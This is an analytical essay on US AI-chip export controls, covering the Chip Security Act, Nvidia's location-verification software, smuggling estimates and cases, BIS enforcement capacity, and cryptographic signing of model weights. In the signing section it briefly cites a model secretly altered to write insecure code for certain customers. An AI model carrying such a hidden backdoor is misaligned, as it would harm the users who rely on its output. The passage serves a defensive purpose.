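Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill covers products in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which include advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. These products would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

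The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The requirement would cover first exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it could apply to a sale of used servers between two companies in Malaysia.

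In spite of its name, the mechanism need not be on the chip. The bill offers several alternatives, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require:

- **Audits.** Someone could periodically inspect the site the government approved or take an inventory there.
- **Certification by a US-based owner.** An American company that owns chips abroad could state in writing that it still has them.
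- **Ping checks.** The chip would signal its location, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls the toughest option.

Certification by the owner is the weakest of these forms of evidence, because it is a signed statement from an interested party. It may still be reasonable to accept it from a company like Microsoft, which has a lot to lose from lying and which American investigators could easily reach. That would save inspectors from visiting data centres where smuggling is unlikely. The bill would be much less useful if the department accepted similar statements from small foreign resellers.

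Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An operator that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The department could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its rules, since nothing in the definition appears to forbid them. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait. Chips exported in the meantime could lack any mechanism, although the department could act before the deadline.

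The bill's wording also limits the rule, which must work "to the maximum extent practicable" with techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day the bill becomes law. Companies wouldn't have to invent new techniques, but they could also argue that a method still in small trials, such as hardware fingerprinting, doesn't qualify.

The Chip Security Act is now close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. A senior House Republican released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that it also includes two other chip-related bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act.

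The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Negotiators softened the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, before including it, so the March wording of the Chip Security Act may also have changed.

Other parts of the defence bill deal with problems that location checks cannot solve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. In principle, that would cover a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia. He said the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Location checks would be more useful under a ban, because any Blackwell chip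 found in Shenzhen would warrant investigation.

### What Nvidia can already do

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software for customers to monitor how their chips perform across several data centres. The software could also indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

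Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and privately said the bill's safeguards were possible. "They never put anything in writing", he said, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had publicly called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible".

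Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. An engineer who says something can be done may also mean a prototype rather than a system that works for every customer. But Nvidia's later actions make his account more believable. On 30 November, less than three weeks after the interview appeared, the company announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

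According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the software is free. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server-reported data and communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorised places. It therefore combines the two ideas behind ping-based verification, which are having a chip identify itself and measuring delay.

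Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, which shows that the software can run outside a laboratory. But smugglers took more than four times as many to China in 2024 and 2025, by the estimate Tavenner cites. Most of the chips it covers probably belong to customers who were willing to install it, so its record so far is weak evidence of how it would work on owners with something to hide. Requiring neoclouds to use it would be a better test of that.

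Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. At most, Nvidia could stop selling to that company. This would matter a great deal to a neocloud that planned to expand, but not to a shell company that had already bought all the chips it wanted. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that products are where they should be.

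Unlike in CSET's proposal, Nvidia supplies the software and decides who must use it. Nvidia has some reason to be strict, since smuggling scandals invite tougher laws. But it loses sales whenever it cuts off a customer, and BIS may see the data only when it conducts an audit. A certified third party could run the same checks without that conflict of interest, if Nvidia gave it the means to verify the chips' signatures.

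Older chips may be a bigger problem. Voltgrid News reports that, according to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which came after the H100. An operator buying forty used H100 servers therefore couldn't use Fleet Intelligence to get signed proof of which chips were in them, even though each H100 has a key that could sign such a proof.

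## The case against tracking chips

Nvidia's software can already check the location of many of its chips, but the company's trade association opposes a law that would make such checks compulsory. Several critics object to the compulsion. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology lobby, accepts that companies have "valid commercial reasons" to verify location but rejects a government mandate. CSIS, a think tank, prefers voluntary checks that would give participating firms easier access to American technology. Other objections apply even to voluntary checks, such as the complaint that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

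### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the association could not support "blanket mandates" for tracking mechanisms, though its members oppose smuggling and work with law enforcement to prevent it. In July 2025, the association and other industry bodies had asked Congress for a full technical review before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

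CSIS sets out the practical problems. Some data centres have no outside internet connection. Big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that sends no signal may just be idle. Nobody has built the worldwide network of trusted servers that the checks would need. According to CSIS, critics of the bill also argue that smugglers could defeat the checks with proxies or artificial delays, and that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years.

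Some of these objections don't apply to the current bill. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by" and extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. The Commerce Department could accept audits from offline sites. Artificial delays wouldn't help a smuggler, because a slower reply makes a chip look farther away.

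Cost is not a strong objection. CSIS's higher estimate for the trusted servers is $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 per chip each year for a million chips, though staff time would add to that.

Supporters also complain of a catch-22. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, points out that the trade groups want proof that the technology works worldwide while opposing the law that would deploy it worldwide. It adds that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia now has its own tool on more than 100,000 processors, which makes it hard to argue that the technology is infeasible.

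"Untested" is a fairer description of the checks, because nobody has shown how they hold up against a well-funded smuggler. The government could pay a team to try to fool the system during the year the bill allows before the requirement starts.

Another criticism is that the mandate is too vague to work. Shao (2026), a law student at New York University, calls the original bill well-intentioned but poorly framed, citing ambiguous wording and a lack of enforcement mechanisms. Shao proposes amending the bill rather than dropping it. Flynn would give BIS more money and staff instead. BIS needs both, but extra investigators would still need to know which of several thousand sites to visit, and they could learn that from location checks.

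### Will foreign buyers trust a tracked chip?

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways into a system) in its H20 chip. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors. Washington had let H20 sales to China resume only weeks earlier, and Nvidia was trying to win back its Chinese customers.

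Critics fear that friendlier countries will react the same way. Flynn expects Chinese companies to market their own chips as "tracking-free". CSIS compares the problem to that of the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of worries about American control through its software. TechNet, another technology lobby, warns that foreign governments may see remote checks on their data centres as a threat to their control over data held in their territory (data sovereignty).

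The Chinese episode is weak evidence for this. China complained when no American law required tracking, and it has its own chipmakers to promote. It would be more worrying if buyers in Germany or Malaysia turned chips down. Six companies told Congress in June 2026 that verification would bring "increased sales" and "faster export approvals", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. That is a prediction too, and companies on both sides have money at stake.

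Also, distrust reduces sales only if buyers can turn to another supplier. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei and other Chinese competitors were still far behind in quality and scale. The objection will become more serious if they catch up.

Supporters have a good answer to the fear that America could switch off a customer's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause under which the bill does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group also says that the bill would send location data to companies, which would contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

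But foreign buyers have some reason to see location checks as a first step towards stricter controls. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, later a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 Foster said a stricter bill would follow in the new year and would require licences to operate advanced processors, according to Newsroom America. Flynn objects that a version of the Chip Security Act raised the possibility of checking what tasks chips were running.

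Congress could reduce the distrust by keeping the scheme narrow and consulting the countries affected. A June 2026 amendment directed the Commerce Department to be flexible where the checks conflict with local laws on privacy or data storage (House Rules Committee, 2026). Many foreign buyers will face tracking even if the bill fails, because Nvidia has said it will require overseas neoclouds to use its own tool.

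### A new target for attackers

Nvidia sells the same chips to American hospitals, allied armies and resellers in Malaysia, so a flaw in a tracking feature could affect all of them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that an attacker might use such a flaw to find sensitive systems or even shut them down. Older chips could keep the flaw for years.

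The main precedent in the case against tracking chips is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while leaving the government able to decrypt them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the mechanism for government access, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

The comparison with the Clipper chip is loose. Clipper was meant to let officials read private messages, while a timed ping reveals a chip's location to within about 50 miles, according to an estimate by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The chips can already sign messages to prove their identity, and operators already use networked software to monitor their temperature and power use. An attacker who wants to find a large data centre can usually look at planning records or satellite images instead.

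Any program that accepts messages from outside can have bugs, and a bug in a program that runs on millions of processors would be very valuable to a hacker. The safest design would be a small program that only answers pings and whose code is open to inspection. Because the bill concerns exports, American hospitals and military sites could leave the program off.

### Renting instead of smuggling

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that a chip's location means little without context. A processor in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a middleman with ties to China. Hoefer thinks tracking would be "regulatory theater" that burdens honest firms while smugglers carry on smuggling. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls for checks on who uses advanced AI systems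 through the cloud, as one of several layers of control.

Critics are right that no location check can identify a chip's user. But a smuggled chip is a bigger loss of control than a rented one. If BIS learns that a data centre in Kuala Lumpur is renting chips to a forbidden customer, the operator can close the account that afternoon. Nobody outside China can cut off access to a chip smuggled into Shenzhen. Governments therefore need checks on customers as well, and the United States introduced a set last month.

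Until then, the rules dealt mainly with who received the chips. The licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad dates from November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian company could still buy chips under its own name and rent them to a Chinese one. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule should stop companies from using such arrangements to get round the restrictions.

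The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that bought forty used servers containing 320 H100s could rent them all to a Chinese company and stay below the limit, unless linked sites brought its total above it.

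Suppose a Malaysian company has 10,000 H100s and plans to rent 2,000 of them to a firm whose parent is in Beijing. A seller that knows about the plan can't deliver the chips without a licence. If the Malaysian company makes the plan after delivery, the change of use can still bring the chips under the rule, even if they now belong to someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

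The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever rents them, unless the user is American-owned. That could hurt Malaysian data centres that depend on Chinese demand, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). The rule formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including the export classification for model weights. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

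Evasion looks fairly easy for a patient customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 without any operator crossing the threshold. Chips scattered across operators would be awkward for training one large model but fine for running a finished one. The customer could also use a front company to hide its parent company.

The new rule makes location checks more useful in one respect, because BIS can now name a specific site in a licence for Malaysia or Singapore and then check whether the chips are still there. If the rule does make renting harder, more Chinese companies may turn back to smugglers, and location checks are better at detecting smuggling than renting.

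### Chips outside the scheme

An American scheme will not track chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. These companies supply a growing share of China's market, and Transformer reported in 2025 that China planned to triple its AI chip output in 2026. CSIS says Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify heavy investment in domestic chipmakers, and expects it to use tracking the same way. Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures as a threat to global supply chains when they moved towards the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

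Chatham House argues that chips matter less than they did, because developers such as China's DeepSeek have found ways to do more with less hardware. But it accepts that export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay smugglers for American chips if domestic ones were as good. Tracking is worth the trouble only while American chips are better and the American government wants to preserve that lead. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that the government might not want to for much longer. It has since loosened the rules for H200 chips and tightened those for rented computing.

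Many chips already in use would escape tracking too. The bill covers only exports and transfers, so an H100 that stays with the same owner in Malaysia would need no new mechanism, and chips already smuggled to Shenzhen certainly won't get one. A later sale could bring older chips under the bill, but someone might have to inspect them in person because Nvidia's tool can't obtain signed proof of identity from an H100. This gap will close slowly as old chips wear out or become obsolete.

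### When a weak certificate is worse than none

A weak certificate can make illicit goods easier to sell, as happened when smugglers of Central African diamonds obtained papers from neighbouring countries. The same could happen with chips, but only if smuggled chips can get the certificate and people then stop making other checks.

In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 used chips on sale are illicit. Buyers who question sellers carefully might reject half of the illicit chips, leaving 25 among the 975 they accept, or 2.6%. If buyers instead rely only on a certificate that screens out 5 of the 50, they will accept 45 illicit chips out of 995, or 4.5%, while feeling safer. Using the certificate as well as their own questions would lower the share slightly, from 2.6% to about 2.3%. A strong certificate that screened out 45 of the 50 would lower it to 0.5% even if buyers asked no questions.

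Buyers sometimes drop their own checks, as electronics companies did when they treated a smelter's audit as proof of clean ore. For chips, this danger is greatest when the evidence is a reseller's own written statement, an audit on a date known in advance, or a registry whose operators accept old chips without asking where they came from. A hurried buyer could also take a successful ping, which might prove that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, to mean that every earlier sale was lawful.

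Narrowly worded certificates would prevent much of this. A certificate could say that a chip with a given number answered from within 800 km of Singapore on 3 December, and that nobody had checked its earlier owners. Officials would also have to avoid reading anything more into it. If a vague certificate excused buyers from further questions, smugglers would have a strong reason to obtain one for every chip they sold.

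## What known smuggling shows about which checks would work

The value of any of these checks depends on how many chips smugglers take to China and how. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before.

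The earlier denial now looks less credible. Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that smugglers sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged chip smuggling, blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and said Nvidia had not knowingly diverted anything, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He had reason to play smuggling down, so his admission is strong evidence that it happens, but it doesn't show how much.

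### How many chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model extrapolates from cases that journalists had reported, multiplying the number of vendors selling restricted chips in China by the number that each sells in a year. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can easily advertise chips that don't exist, or that another seller is advertising too.

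Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling up to the end of 2025 in a different unit, H100-equivalents. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its top speed on 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. Epoch AI's figures imply a value of about 0.3 for the older A100 and about 2.5 for the newer B200, so a load of 1,000 A100s, 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s is 3,000 chips but about 3,800 H100-equivalents.

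Epoch AI, a research group, made two estimates and combined them. The first adds up alleged diversions, discounts the doubtful ones and scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second counts vendors in China, as Grunewald and Fist did, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass them, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate gives more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities, but it is still closer to the second because both have a long tail of very high values.

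Tavenner names no source for the figure of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. It may be Epoch AI's estimate in another unit, since Epoch's median is 466,000 when counted in chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk separately estimated 452,000, but in H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in chips | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
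| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates of 140,000 and 660,000 differ by a factor of nearly five, mostly because one covers an extra year and they use different units. For 2024 alone, the two medians in chips are only about 25% apart. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of their vendor model.

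Customs records provide evidence about smuggling that doesn't depend on detected cases. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap well. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but the exporter has good reason to hide them from everyone else. Differences in how the two countries classify servers or record goods passing through could also explain some of the gap. At the prices in the Super Micro case, described below, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips.

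### Where custody broke

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The larger concerns the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Wally Liaw, outside broker Willy Sun and a manager in the company's Taiwan office. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China. Of that total, the indictment explicitly puts only $510 million worth, from spring 2025, in China.

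Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

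The chain of custody broke after Super Micro delivered the servers to the Southeast Asian company. The papers for that sale named the company as the end user, and prosecutors say the defendants helped falsify them. A certificate that relied on those papers would have contained the same false claim, and so would a registry. But a registry might have led somebody to ask why a company with nowhere to put about 80,000 chips kept ordering more.

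The dummy servers mentioned earlier were allegedly meant to fool two inspections, one by Super Micro in August 2025 and a later one by the Commerce Department. An inspector who only counted boxes could miss them. But if half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, switching on seven at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one. A location check would probably have worked too, but slowly, because the company claimed the servers were in storage, and chips in storage don't respond to location checks.

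Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is a less certain case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 may be in China or still in crates. According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office, US officials found restricted chips in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, and offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty. The Justice Department is investigating, but Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

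Nobody can say whether the chain of custody broke or, if it did, at which sale. A registry combined with a stock count would have revealed the gap, since that is essentially how it was found. Ownership checks might have raised questions earlier, because Megaspeed was once part of a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed also blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, which supports using location checks, since they don't require the owner to let anyone in.

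Senators asked Huang about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang denied sharing sensitive company information with her. Even so, it would be better if someone other than Nvidia counted the chips.

This September, C4ADS mapped three routes to China. One relied on Megaspeed's tangled ownership, and another ran through ordinary trading companies. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

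The chain of custody for these shipments broke at re-export. The study counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so the traders had not disguised them very well. A certificate would probably have helped most here. A customs officer who demanded a licence for every chip named on the papers could have stopped the shipments if the local government was willing to enforce American rules, but traders would soon have learned to describe the chips as something else. The proposed rule that companies report transactions of more than 100 items would probably have missed most of these shipments because they were so small.

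The remaining route ends at Chinese universities and research institutes. They procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). The contracts listed ordinary civilian uses, and the chips were often part of much larger orders. For example, a state telecoms institute ordered four A100s for a "communications management platform" from a supplier that Nvidia had not authorised.

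By then the chain of custody had broken at an earlier sale that can't be identified from the contracts. For some older chips it may never have broken, because A800s could lawfully enter China until October 2023. A certificate would have made no difference to buyers who wanted the chips with or without one. Location checks would not have helped much either, since Nvidia's software can't get signed proof of identity from chips this old. Investigators might have learned from a registry who last declared a chip, if they could get its number.

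Some schemes start inside the United States. Prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The defendants allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company. In a scheme like this, the smugglers get the chips when the American company sells them. The simplest check is for the seller to find out who in Thailand would use the chips, and it is the only check that happens before they leave.

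Applying each check to the five cases gives the results below. They are inferences, since nobody has tested the checks on these schemes.

| Case | Certificate | Registry | Inspection | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (charges, one guilty plea) | No, the papers were false | Perhaps, from the size of the orders | Yes, if the inspector switched servers on | Probably, after a delay |
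| Megaspeed (under investigation) | Doubtful | Yes, with a stock count | Yes, where the company allowed it | Probably, but crated chips would look missing too |
| 50 shipments through Asia (from trade records) | Probably, if customs demanded one | Only if it covered small sales | Unlikely to reach such small traders | Only for chips that can answer |
| University purchases (from contracts) | No | Only for tracing chips afterwards | No, US inspectors have little access | Not for older chips |
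| Scheme through Thailand (charges) | Perhaps, if it covered the end user | Not before the sale | Perhaps, at the declared site | Only after export |

No single check does well in every row. Location checks and inspections look strongest against the two big cases, which matter most for training large models. Even the Super Micro case depends mostly on allegations, although Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that the scheme existed. The best-established volumes are much smaller. In the Hao Global case, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that probably reached China, less than 1% of the total on Epoch AI's list.

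### What BIS can handle

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, and only 54 took place before shipment. At the rate discussed earlier, 70 visits a month per million chips, inspections for one million chips would take 840 visits a year, nearly half the 2025 total.

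Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks. A Senate report counted 11 of these officers worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware, and Grunewald and Fist counted six across East, South and Southeast Asia. If there were still 11 in fiscal 2025, each did about 147 checks on average, or about three a week. BIS says it has greatly expanded its enforcement staff in 2026, so their workload may have fallen.

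Grunewald and Fist calculated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls. Enforcement has since become tougher, with penalties rising from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, though much of that was unrelated to AI chips. The largest case BIS highlights from 2025 concerned chip-design software and hardware.

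BIS has also lost track of checks it had already approved. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed all 642 checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. That is about one check for every 14,600 exports, which is less alarming than it sounds because most exports are harmless. More seriously, 99 of the checks were still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of them and had let the other 76 run past their deadlines, half of those by more than a year.

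In 13 of those cases the results were unsatisfactory, but BIS had not put the Chinese companies on its watch list. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors. BIS's tracking system can't remind officials about overdue checks, so they have to look through the records one at a time. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations, which include regular reports to senior officials, and it plans to replace the system.

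BIS struggled to manage a few hundred checks, and location checks could give it far more leads than that to follow up. Some of the money for a tracking scheme would therefore have to pay for staff and software inside BIS.

### The smuggling nobody has found

Feldgoise compared chip smuggling to an iceberg in the interview with Tavenner and said it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% is below the water. Suppose the known cases account for 200,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China. The true total is 250,000 if investigators and journalists have found 80% of all smuggling, 800,000 if they have found 25%, and 2 million if they have found 10%.

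Epoch AI allows for that whole range and uses about 25% as its middle value, partly because similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. It argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than many other illicit goods because catching a repeat offender exposes old deals as well as new ones. The argument is reasonable, but the 25% figure is still a guess by analogy, and the final estimate depends heavily on it.

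Journalists have found smuggling that prosecutors had not yet brought to court. In mid-2024, according to Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee, they interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the eight networks together would have moved at least 16,000 chips.

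The hidden cases may also differ from the known ones. A scheme worth billions leaves a trail of orders, warehouses and people who might talk, so investigators have a fair chance of finding it. A trader who ships one server at a time may never attract attention. C4ADS could find some small purchases because state institutions publish their contracts, but private Chinese companies don't have to. Inspections and stock counts at big buyers would catch much of the hidden smuggling if most of it is large schemes like Super Micro's, but would miss most of it if it is thousands of small sales. In that case, a registry that covered every sale would be more useful.

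Known cases are an even poorer guide to how smugglers would respond to a new check. The alleged dummy servers were a response to inspections, but none of the five cases shows a smuggler trying to defeat a location check, so the last column of the table is the least certain. Well-funded smugglers might find a way around pings or switch to older chips that can't answer them.

Auditing a random sample of exported chips would give a much better estimate of undetected smuggling than more prosecutions or BIS's existing checks, in which staff deliberately pick shipments that look risky. If auditors chose 3,000 exported chips at random and could not find 30 of them, they could estimate that about 1% of all exported chips were missing, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. Some of the missing chips would have been lost or scrapped rather than smuggled. Auditors would also need a reliable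 list of exported chips to sample from, which does not exist yet.

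## Signing model weights and recording their ancestry

Although a government could one day list every exported chip, nobody could list every copy of a model's weights. Ordinary software is just as easy to copy, and its makers certify it by signing it. A phone checks the maker's signature before it installs an update, and the check works regardless of how many copies exist or which server the update came from. Supporters of model signing want users to be able to check weights the same way.

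Google (2025) argues for signing partly because nobody can inspect weights by eye. A programmer may notice a suspicious line in source code, but a model altered to write insecure code for certain customers would show only slightly different numbers among billions. Users therefore need another way to find out who published a file and whether anybody has changed it since.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

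A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file contains a single word or a 140-gigabyte model. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a very different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

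A hash doesn't show who published a file, because an attacker who replaces the file on a website can also replace the hash beside it. The publisher therefore adds a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key, much as a chip signs a challenge during attestation.

An attacker could still steal the secret key, or a dishonest employee could misuse it. A public log of signatures makes this easier to notice. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but can't secretly edit old ones. Each new entry changes a hash of the whole log, so if the operator altered an old entry, the log would no longer match the hashes that outsiders had saved. A company can watch the log for models signed in its name without permission.

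### Signing and checking a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with several kinds of keys and certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends using Sigstore, an open-source signing service, which works like this:

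1. The developer runs a signing program on the folder that contains the model. The program hashes every file, including the weights and configuration, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a public key to the developer's account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
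4. The developer publishes the model along with the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry.
5. A user downloads everything and tells the checking program whose signature to expect. The program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature and certificate.

If the check passes, the named account signed these exact files, since changing even one weight would make it fail. The user has to know which account to expect, because an impostor can produce a valid signature from an account with a similar name.

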